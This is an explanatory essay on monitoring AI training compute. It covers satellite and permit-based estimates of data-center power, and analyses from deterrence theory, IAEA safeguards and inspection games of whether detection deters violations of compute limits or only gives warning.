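# Does monitoring AI training compute deter anyone, or only give warning?

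## What is being watched, and how warning differs from deterrence

Monitoring AI training compute means collecting information about the chips, buildings and electricity that companies and states use to produce large AI models. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a body of data. Training the largest models takes installations big enough to photograph from orbit, which governments, research institutes and journalists now track. Some hope this tracking will deter the builders, since a state or company that knows others can see its installations may decide not to build them, or not to use them in forbidden ways. A more modest expectation is that it will give everyone else some warning while the builders carry on as before. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both start from the same photographs.

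### Why a leading model needs a building

The size of a training job is measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, and multiplying that speed by the training time gives the training compute.

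OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, for example, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips with a combined top speed of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that compiles public data on AI. Epoch AI estimates that the training run, for a model released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which would take 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days, at top speed. Real clusters never hold their top speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At a third of that speed, the run would take a little over three months.

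Epoch AI's figure for training compute counts only the final run that produces a model and leaves out the experiments before it. By that count, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although the whole project probably took more. Anyone who watches only for record-breaking runs can therefore miss a developer whose total compute use is rising.

No single machine can do this work in a useful time. According to Epoch AI's guide, a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers split the job across tens of thousands of chips. Engineers pack the chips close together because they have to exchange intermediate results constantly. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot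 carry away that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large outdoor chillers or cooling towers then release the heat into the atmosphere.

A training cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can train one model together. It may fill one data center or several, and training one model across separate sites is called distributed training. Substations, backup generators and often a power plant surround the chips. About 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Epoch AI notes that a project of this kind is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, to which it is often compared.

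### How large the clusters are now

Electric power is the most convenient measure of a cluster from outside. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The figures below are for November 2026 and come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its companion directory, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). They give IT power, which is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone, and compute in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. The last column is calculated by division.

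| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100 equivalents) | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

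New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, is the largest cluster by power, and Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is the largest by compute. The first four rows are roughly the four largest operating sites by either measure. The table also includes Horinger, a large Chinese site with about 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, for comparison. Horinger's Huawei chips deliver well under half as much compute per megawatt as the chips at Abilene, so an observer who knows a site's power but misidentifies its chips can still badly misjudge its compute.

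These numbers are soon out of date. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest by planned power of the sites it tracks, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

The record for training runs is older and less reliable. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times GPT-4. That estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so someone has very likely used more compute than Grok 4 without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate how much.

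Outsiders know much more about the buildings than about what happens inside them. Epoch AI reports that its power estimates, which are based on images, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. For training compute, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's dataset, gives a 90 percent range of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and about 31 for the speculative entries. A data center can also serve many users at once, and its owner need not devote all of it to one training run.

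The timing of a warning matters as much as its accuracy. An observer may get a year's notice of a new cluster but almost no notice of a training run on it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A training run can be far shorter. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so if all of Colossus 2 worked on one model at 40 percent of top speed, it would repeat the whole Grok 4 run in about 13 days.

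### Monitoring is not yet verification

Monitoring means collecting information about an activity, with or without the consent of the people who carry it out. Open-source reporting is monitoring that relies on public material, such as commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" when a state monitors with its own satellites and other remote sensors, without asking permission.

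Verification also requires a stated rule or agreement, and uses the information to judge whether a party is keeping it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as the ability to detect non-compliance. It calls for detection that is early, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that a violation would very probably come to light. Its examples of rules are a cap on the FLOP in a single run and a limit on the size of a data center. A satellite image can help a great deal in judging whether a state has kept to a size limit, but it helps very little with a cap on runs, because the run happens indoors, on chips that may be legal to own.

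People also use "verification" more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared satellite images of a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the first Colossus site in Memphis with what companies had announced about them, and found inconsistencies. The report calls this independent verification, and the method does check companies' claims. But a company that falls behind its own announced schedule has not violated a limit on AI development, so the comparison is little evidence of whether satellites could be used to police one.

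### Warning, reassurance and deterrence

Suppose the information is good. It can still do quite different things for the people who have it.

Monitoring may give observers warning, meaning that the information arrives early enough for them to prepare. This doesn't depend on the builder changing course or even knowing that anyone is looking. Observers may prefer to watch in secret, since a builder who knows what revealed one site can hide the next one better.

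It may also provide reassurance, the justified belief that a rival is not cheating. A state might be willing to limit its own clusters if it could be confident that others were doing the same, and Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept rules more readily when they can check them. Reassurance comes from finding nothing, and finding nothing is worth only as much as the search. Say an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has an undeclared cluster, one whose existence the owner has not disclosed to those entitled, or wishing, to know. If the search would catch such a cluster nine times in ten and comes back empty, the chance drops to about 2 percent (0.02 out of 0.82). If it would catch only three in ten, an empty result leaves the chance at about 15 percent, hardly better than before. (Both figures assume that the search never raises a false alarm, a finding of prohibited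 activity where there is none.)

Deterrence is more demanding than warning because it has to persuade a party not to act, by leading it to expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. Strategists who wrote about nuclear weapons in the early Cold War distinguished two ways of doing this. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, such as sanctions, a fine or the loss of a license. Deterrence by denial convinces the party that the act will not work, for instance because suppliers will withhold the chips or someone will disable the cluster before the model is ready. Denial depends much more heavily on timely detection, because it has to take effect before the violator has what it wanted, whereas a late punishment can still hurt.

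### One photograph, two outcomes

Norland and Vesta are two invented states. In March a commercial satellite photographs a site in Norland with eight large halls. Four have roofs, two of those have chillers beside them, and the substation has no transformers yet. Analysts in Vesta estimate that the site will reach 600 MW and open the following spring. Vesta uses the year to invest in its own clusters, tighten security at its laboratories and have its cyber-defense agency prepare for a stronger class of model. Norland finishes on schedule and starts training.

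That photograph gave Vesta excellent warning but did nothing to deter Norland. Norland's leaders had always known that satellites pass overhead. They went ahead because being seen carried no penalty: they had broken no rule, and Vesta had never threatened to act against a site of this kind.

For the same photograph to help deter Norland, Vesta would have had to tell Norland beforehand where the line was (no site above 300 MW without foreign inspectors, say) and how Vesta would respond if Norland crossed it. Vesta would have needed the means to respond, and Norland would have had to believe that it would. How strong that belief must be depends on what Norland stands to gain, which the next section covers. Vesta would also have had to convince Norland that Vesta would leave it alone if it stayed under the line, because a state that expects sanctions either way might as well build.

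Vesta's response could be of either kind. It might threaten to shut Norland's banks out of its markets, which is punishment. Or, if Norland's chips come from Vesta's factories, Vesta might stop the shipments as soon as the roofs go on, leaving Norland with eight empty halls. Planners in Norland who expected that would have little reason to start building.

Vesta's task is harder because the site is already half-built. Suppose the site costs $20 billion, Norland values the result at $25 billion, and a penalty of $8 billion is certain. Before construction starts, Norland would lose $3 billion by going ahead, so it should drop the project. Once it has spent $10 billion that it cannot recover, finishing costs another $10 billion and brings in $25 billion, which leaves Norland $7 billion better off than if it stopped, even after the penalty. The threat that would have prevented construction is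 now too weak to halt it. Strategists call making a party halt or undo something already under way "compellence", and they generally think it is harder than deterrence. But the training run has not yet started when the satellite photographs the site, so Vesta can still try to deter it.

### Who might hold back, and from what

Norland is a rival state bound by no agreement, so Vesta has to set the line and make the threat itself. For a company under domestic law, the legislature writes the rule, a regulator can demand records instead of inferring activity from satellite images, and courts can impose the penalty. A state that has signed an agreement has accepted the rule and perhaps inspections, but no court can reliably force it to comply. The same satellite monitoring may well deter a cloud company in Texas but not a foreign government.

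The acts being monitored differ, as the parties do. Building a cluster is slow and conspicuous, while starting a large run is quick and happens indoors, and a cluster that observers have known about for years can begin a forbidden run without any new construction. Hiding a cluster or a run is a separate act, and an owner can be deterred from hiding without being deterred from building. An owner who expects observers to find the site anyway, and who would have to pay more to conceal the cluster than to build it, will declare it and keep building. Observers then have better information, but the number of clusters is no lower.

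### Deterrence in two directions

The deterrence discussed so far restrains the builder, but a visible build-up may also deter those who see it. A government might want rivals to see its clusters and conclude that they cannot catch up, or that threatening it would be unwise. Satellites would then help the builder, which would have good reason to leave the site in plain view.

Anyone who claims that watching clusters deters should therefore be able to say who refrains, from what, and for fear of whom. Publicity is a useful clue to whether a builder fears punishment. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced a one-gigawatt data center called Hyperion on a site almost the size of Manhattan. Investors and recruits seem likelier audiences than foreign ministries, but a company that announces a project like this does not expect to be punished for building it. A builder that wants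 to impress also gains from looking bigger than it is, while one that fears punishment does not. Mismatches between announcement and construction, like those the Federation of American Scientists found, therefore also matter because they can reveal exaggeration to outside observers, as well as concealment.

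## Working out whether detection would deter

Norland, in the example above, built its cluster in full view because it had nothing to lose by being seen. Some American defense analysts think that being seen can itself harm a state, so a state under constant watch will behave better. They were writing about Chinese and Russian military moves, but their argument and the replies to it depend on what a watched government stands to lose, which matters equally for data centers.

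### The case for deterrence by detection

Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020), in *Deterrence by Detection*, proposed keeping drones on long patrols over places such as the Taiwan Strait and the Black Sea. They worried most about the fait accompli, in which a state seizes territory before its opponents can react. Their premise was that a state is less likely to try this if it knows that others are watching constantly and can publicize what it does. The plan needed 92 aircraft, all from existing fleets, and would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate.

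Watching could restrain an aggressor in two ways. Early detection gives defenders time to position forces so that the attack fails, which is deterrence by denial. Exposure also damages the aggressor's reputation and helps others justify countermeasures, which is a mild form of punishment. Mahnken and colleagues thought detection only had to be likely enough to make leaders doubt that they would succeed. They also accepted drones without stealth, because being seen would help the drones deter. A hidden sensor can give warning, but it can deter only someone who suspects it is there.

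Senior officers took up the idea, as David Trachtenberg, a critic of it, recounts in a 2023 essay reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026). General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, wanted to convince adversaries that "there's nothing they can do that we're not going to see." General Frank McKenzie and a co-author thought it could work on Iran. They cited November 2022, when the United States released intelligence suggesting that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack followed. They admitted that such examples guarantee nothing, and this one is weak evidence because Iran may never have decided to attack.

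In 2021, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) replied to the drone proposal in *Bad Idea*, part of a CSIS series meant to provoke debate. She argued that deterrence by detection lacks both the technical capability and a credible will to respond. The proposed fleet would still observe the South China Sea only periodically, and someone would have to pick out the few important images from an enormous number. An adversary that acts and meets no response will conclude that it can carry on. If the evidence is published, an adversary that learns from it how it was detected may close off that source.

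Harding considered the lack of will the bigger flaw. Russia denied responsibility for seizing Crimea and suffered limited consequences despite plenty of public evidence, and better sensors would not have changed that.

She later added a note saying that there is "no prospect of deterrence without detection," since both punishment and denial start from knowing what the other side is doing. Her complaint was that detection is only the start. The drone proposal's defenders do not really deny this. Mahnken, Sharp and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing Deterrence by Detection*, wrote that their concept covers the observing part of deterrence and leaves out the retaliating part. Both sides therefore agree that detection is necessary, but they differ over how much it achieves when the watched party doubts that anyone will act on it.

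Trachtenberg argues that exposing a plan in advance achieves little, though he grants that it is not always futile. He cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which went ahead even though the United States had publicly predicted it.

### Iklé's question

The same objection came up before the superpowers had any arms control treaties with each other. Fred Iklé (1960), who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discussed it in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection*. He began with the point that a potential violator will ignore the risk of detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains, then went through what those consequences might be.

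Fred Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Diplomats were then discussing a nuclear test ban, and most of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that even very probable detection will not deter a nation that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

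Iklé doubted most of the available responses to a violation. World opinion was weak because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might decide it had more important business with the violator. He thought such sanctions would achieve little without military measures behind them.

Among the military measures, Iklé separated those that restore the balance from those that punish. Suppose two countries agree to stop building a weapon, one cheats, and the other starts building again. This restores the balance, but the cheater is no worse off than if it had never signed, and it would have been ahead if nobody had noticed. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." To deter cheating, the injured country had to show it was ready to go further, accepting higher military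 spending and the risk of a fiercer arms race. He called this a "double sacrifice" and doubted that countries would make it.

An agreement to limit training clusters would face the same difficulty. If Vesta's only response to a violation by Norland would be to stop observing the limit too, Norland has little reason to comply.

### The calculation

Simple arithmetic can show how likely detection and response must be to deter a violation. Suppose Norland has agreed to a limit on training runs and is considering a secret run above it. If Norland gets away with the run, it gains G. If Vesta detects the run in time and responds, Norland loses that gain and suffers a further loss C. Let d be Norland's estimate of the chance that Vesta detects the run in time, and r its estimate of the chance that Vesta responds once it has detected the run.

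The chance that Vesta both detects and responds is d × r. Norland therefore expects the following from cheating:

(1 − d × r) × G − d × r × C

If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. Cheating is the worse choice when the expression above is negative, and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

d × r > G / (G + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold that detection and response together must exceed. It depends only on the gain relative to the cost. The table illustrates the condition with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

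| Gain (G) | Cost (C) | Detection (d) | Response (r) | d × r | Bar | Does Norland hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.91 | No |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | No |

In the first row, Vesta detects nine in ten violations but responds to only three in ten of those it detects, a combined chance of 0.27. Perfect detection, in the second row, raises that only to 0.30. These rows illustrate the objection in Harding's CSIS essay that no amount of surveillance will deter when r is below the bar. Doubling r to 0.6 does deter, even with detection still at nine in ten.

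It is usually best to work on whichever chance is lower. Starting from the first row, raising the chance of detection by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the combined chance, while raising the chance of response by 0.1 adds 0.09. The chance of detecting a large cluster being built in the open is probably close to 1 already, so better satellites would add almost nothing to deterrence. Outsiders can see very little of a training run inside a known building, so detection may well be the lower chance there.

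In the last two rows, the gain from cheating is large. If Norland thinks the run is worth ten times the loss Vesta can impose, it will go ahead even if it is sure that Vesta will respond to any run it detects. A government might value a run this highly if it believes that whoever has the leading AI model will dominate the next century. So might a government that only fears falling behind, because G includes any loss it thinks it avoids by cheating.

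Vesta can try to lower the bar by threatening something worse, and some proposals go as far as sabotage. If Norland stood to gain 100 and d × r were 0.54, C would have to exceed 85 to deter it. But severe threats tend to be expensive or dangerous for the country that makes them, which makes them harder to believe. Suppose Norland stands to gain 10 and Vesta doubles C from 10 to 20, which lowers the bar from 0.50 to 0.33. If Norland finds the new threat less credible and its estimate of r drops from 0.6 to 0.35, d × r falls to about 0.32, which is below the new bar, so Vesta no longer deters Norland.

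Iklé's restorative measures are a special case. Restoring the balance takes away the gain but adds no penalty, so C is zero and the bar is 1. Deterrence would then require both detection and response to be certain, and even that would only make Norland indifferent.

All of this assumes that Vesta detects the violation early enough to take away the gain. If detection comes too late, Norland keeps G and Vesta can only punish. The condition then becomes d × r > G / C, which is harder to meet. With gain and cost both at 10, d × r must exceed 1 instead of 0.5.

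Norland's data center from the previous section works like this, because Norland would have kept its cluster even if it were penalized. Before construction, Norland stood to gain $5 billion and faced an $8 billion penalty, so it would have dropped the plan only if it thought the penalty was at least 63 percent likely. Once the site was half-built, Norland would have gone ahead even if it had been sure of the penalty.

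### When honesty does not pay either

So far Norland has lost nothing by complying. That is too kind to Vesta's monitoring, which will sometimes raise a false alarm. Call the chance of a false alarm f, and assume that Vesta responds to a false alarm as readily as to a true one. An honest Norland then expects to lose f × r × C. It will keep complying only if cheating would be at least as bad, which gives:

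r × C × (d − f) ≥ (1 − d × r) × G

The left side is the extra punishment Norland expects if it cheats rather than complies, and the right side is the gain it expects from cheating. Deterrence worked in the third row of the table, but it fails if we add a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The left side is then 0.6 × 10 × 0.7, or 4.2, and the right side is 0.46 × 10, or 4.6, so Norland does better by cheating even though Vesta's detection, resolve and penalty are unchanged. Deterrence works in this example only if the false-alarm rate stays below about 0.13.

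At the extreme, f equals d, and Vesta is as likely to accuse an honest Norland as a guilty one. The left side is then zero and the threat has no effect, because Norland suffers equally either way. John Kirby, the Pentagon spokesman, gave this reason in February 2022 for not imposing sanctions on Russia before it had attacked anyone. In remarks reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, he argued that a country punished for something it has not done "might as well just go ahead and do it."

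Detection and false alarms usually rise together, since an analyst who makes accusations on weaker evidence will catch more violations and accuse more innocent parties. When G and C are equal, each percentage point of extra detection makes up for two points of extra false alarms. This tolerance for false alarms depends on r staying fixed, as the formula assumes. False alarms are likely to lower r, because governments stop acting on accusations they have learned to distrust. Roberts describes something close to this among American allies. After Washington failed to persuade them that Soviet forces and their proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, many concluded that Washington could not be trusted with evidence. He adds that allies also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in sanctions.

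### What the arithmetic leaves out

The numbers above are invented, and nobody can measure d or r for a real government nearly that precisely. The model is better for finding which assumption a claim of deterrence depends on than for predicting what a state will do.

One large omission is that states interact repeatedly. A state that expects to benefit from an agreement for many years may forgo a violation that would otherwise be in its interest. Repetition can also weaken deterrence, because each unanswered violation gives other states a reason to lower their estimate of r.

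The model also treats Norland as a single person weighing the national interest, but the leaders who order a secret run may expect to gain prestige while the public bears the sanctions. Vesta's government might have strong strategic reasons to respond and still hold back because an election is near or its own companies sell to Norland.

Norland's calculation depends only on what it believes, and its beliefs can be wrong. Mahnken and colleagues describe a case in which China moves forces to test whether anyone notices. If China hears nothing, its leaders may conclude that the move went unnoticed, even if American analysts watched all of it. Deterrence by detection therefore requires observers to reveal some of what they see, which may show the other side what to hide.

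Finally, d and r affect each other. Clear, public evidence makes a response easier to justify, while ambiguous evidence gives reluctant allies a reason to wait. Better monitoring can therefore raise both, which is the best argument that it would deter more than the table suggests. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, though Harding's example of Crimea suggests it can be small.

### How nuclear inspectors set targets

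The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to put these ideas into practice. Its inspectors check that states with safeguards agreements do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. In its safeguards glossary, the agency lists deterrence as one of the aims and expects a state considering a weapon to hold back because of "the risk of early detection." It describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect. The agency therefore sets targets for detection.

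The first requirement is an amount worth detecting. This amount, called a "significant quantity", is roughly the nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium at lower enrichment, which needs more work before it can be used in a bomb, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

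The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these "conversion times" to work out how quickly it must detect a diversion, and so how often inspectors must check each material.

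The inspection goal for a facility has two parts, quantity and timeliness. Inspectors must do enough to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, and they must check often enough during the year to rule out a sudden removal. The agency can also set a required probability of detection, such as the chance of noticing within a given time that a state has diverted one significant quantity.

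It separates sudden removals from slow ones because they need different checks. A state might take a full significant quantity at once, which frequent visits should reveal, or remove a little at a time, which may show up only when the accounts fail to balance.

A limit on training compute would need similar numbers, with a quantity of FLOP instead of kilograms and the time needed for a forbidden run instead of the conversion time. By the estimate in the previous section, all of Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 13 days, which is within the range of conversion times for plutonium oxide. An owner who diverted only 5 percent of the cluster would need about 260 days for the same run, so inspectors would have to look for both fast and slow runs.

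The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to the amount. The physics of a nuclear weapon does not change from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so any figure in FLOP would need regular revision.

The IAEA's targets are also all about d. Its inspectors can report a violation, but governments decide whether anything happens to the violator.

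### Why a few inspections can be enough

Inspectors can rarely check everything all the time, so mathematicians have used models called inspection games to study how much a limited number of inspections can achieve. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party, the "inspectee," keeps to legal rules. The inspector wants above all to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as soon as possible. The field grew out of arms control in the 1960s, and the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes its spread to subjects such as auditing and environmental monitoring.

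A few inspections can suffice when the bar, G / (G + C), is low. Suppose a passenger saves $3 by traveling without a ticket but must pay the fare and a $57 fine if an inspector comes. The bar is 3/60, so inspectors need to check only one journey in twenty, provided passengers cannot tell which one. With the stakes in the last row of the table, inspectors would have to check 91 percent of the time, so partial inspection would reduce the number of inspections very little.

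Timing matters as much as number. Imagine that inspectors visit a cluster the size of Colossus 2 every second Monday. A forbidden run that starts on Monday evening and takes 13 days will finish on the Sunday before the next visit. If the run leaves no traces, 26 visits a year give a detection chance of zero. Now suppose the inspectors choose each morning at random whether to come, with a chance of about 5 percent. They make about 19 visits a year and have an even chance of arriving during the run. If Vesta needs five days to respond, only a visit in the first eight days is any use, and keeping that even chance takes about 30 visits a year. (All these figures assume that an inspector who arrives during a forbidden run will recognize it, which is far from guaranteed.)

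Inspectors can lose much of this advantage if the inspectee can count their visits. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analyzed this problem in 1962. In the smallest version of his game, Vesta has one inspection to use over two nights, and Norland needs one night to cheat. Suppose Norland gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. If Norland could not see the visits, Vesta could choose the night by coin toss, and cheating would gain Norland nothing on average. But Norland can see them, so it can wait through the first night. If the inspector comes, no inspection is left for the second night, so Norland cheats and gains 10. If nobody comes, the inspection must fall on the second night, so Norland stays honest and gains nothing. When Vesta chooses the night by coin toss, waiting therefore gains Norland 5 on average.

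With a single inspection, Vesta does best to use it on the first night one time in three. Norland can still expect about 3.3, whether it cheats at once or waits. Vesta would do better to decide by coin toss each night whether to inspect. It would still make one inspection on average, but Norland could no longer use a first-night inspection to predict whether there will be one on the second. Vesta would have to be prepared to pay for inspections on both nights.

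Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician, found in 1966 that an inspector can also gain by announcing its strategy. Suppose an undetected violation harms Vesta 20 times as much as an inspection costs it. If Norland always complied, Vesta would stop inspecting, and Norland would start to cheat. When neither side can commit itself, the stable outcome has Norland cheating 5 percent of the time, just enough to justify inspections. If Vesta instead publicly commits to inspecting slightly more often than the bar requires, Norland does best by always complying. Vesta should therefore publish the probability of inspection and keep the dates secret, though it will be hard to keep inspecting at that rate after years in which inspectors have found nothing.

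Later work by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty studied games in which the players care how long a violation goes undetected, as they would if a training run were under way. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) deals with inspections that can give wrong results. If timing does not matter to the players, the inspector can judge a test by its overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation. When inspections continue indefinitely and delay matters, the average time before an alarm is a better measure. For example, a monitor with a 1 percent daily chance of a false alarm will flag an honest site about once every hundred days.

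In these models, detection generally guarantees a response. Avenhaus's definition says that a violation the inspector observes "will incur punishment," which sets r at 1. Real inspectors cannot assume this. In the case with a bar of 0.5 and r at 0.3, Norland would be better off cheating even with a permanent inspector in every hall.

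## Measuring a training cluster from outside

In the inspection games above, Vesta knows what Norland's cluster could do if Norland misused it. Vesta can work out much of this without Norland's permission. Its analysts estimate the site's electric power from the cooling equipment visible in a photograph, then the number of chips from the power, and then the cluster's speed in FLOP per second from the number of chips. Each step adds some error. The result is also an estimate of the cluster's maximum speed, which may be well above its actual speed on a given day.

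Epoch AI publishes its version of this procedure, including its formulas and known mistakes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a similar model but sells it to companies, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Finding the site

Analysts usually find a data center by following a lead rather than by scanning the planet. Epoch AI's leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, according to its *Methodology*. *The New York Times*, for example, first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. The analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. A search sometimes turns up other sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in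 New Albany, Ohio, the analysts came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Permits provide much of the information that a photograph leaves out. American developers have to apply to local authorities before they build, and many authorities put the documents online. Applications for air quality permits are especially useful. Nearly every data center has backup diesel generators, and because these pollute, the developer has to declare their number and size. The same file may contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, including any not yet started.

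An analyst studying a rival state may have no permits or company disclosures to work from. For a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists only satellite images, the cooling model and information about Chinese chips as its evidence. It estimates the site's power at 221 MW but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, the sites it covered held an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI put the share at 44 percent, across 86 sites, in September 2026, and at 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Sites may be missing without being secret, because Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and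 has trouble finding those below 100 MW, which together may hold a good deal of compute.

### Recognizing what is in the picture

A data hall looks much like a warehouse from above, so analysts identify it by the equipment around it. The table combines guidance from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Feature | How it looks from above | What it tells the analyst | What can mislead |
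|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | Floor area | A warehouse looks similar, but has trucks and loading bays |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | Supply from the grid | In China and the Gulf it is often indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units with round exhaust stacks | Power produced on site | The power plant may be miles away |
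| Backup generators | Rows of plain boxes without fans | Often the site's peak load | The largest sites increasingly have less backup than their peak load |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few very large fans | Heat the site can remove | Air-cooled condensers look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Heat the site can remove | The fans blur in all but the sharpest images |

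Image resolution limits which of these an analyst can use. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten meters per pixel, which is sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or finer, and each image can cost thousands of dollars.

Even a sharp image reveals little about some buildings. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as developers pack more power into each rack.

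### Dating the construction

A series of images lets analysts follow a site from cleared land through foundations, steel frame and roof to the arrival of cooling equipment. They can then check the builder's account of its progress. The Federation of American Scientists found the inconsistencies at Ajman this way.

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center developer based in the Emirates, announced that it had broken ground at Ajman on a site of 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the site's outline and disturbed soil, which confirms that work had begun. Khazna also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

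On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows bare ground, with no foundation, where part of the main building would stand. Builders could hardly have caught up in 18 days. Images from late May and June still show work on the floor, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but thinks the company overstated the project's progress. In the same April update, Khazna moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

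Ajman is good evidence that outsiders can check a construction claim to within a few weeks, but weaker evidence that they can spot a data center early. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, a satellite photographed two fenced construction yards on the land, and nothing in them indicated what Khazna was going to build.

Analysts also want to know when a finished building starts working, and Epoch AI has looked for signs of this at Huawei's Horinger site. Many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves colored smears in the image. In March 2026 the site's Building 4 had its cooling towers, but the image showed no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI concluded that the building was not yet running at full capacity. In May it saw cars parked outside and smears on the fans, and counted the building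 as operational.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Cooling is therefore a useful clue to power use, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media. Analysts can then use the power to estimate compute and cost.

Epoch AI's cooling model comes from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The researchers found that a unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans go a long way toward predicting how much heat it can remove. They then calculate:

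IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

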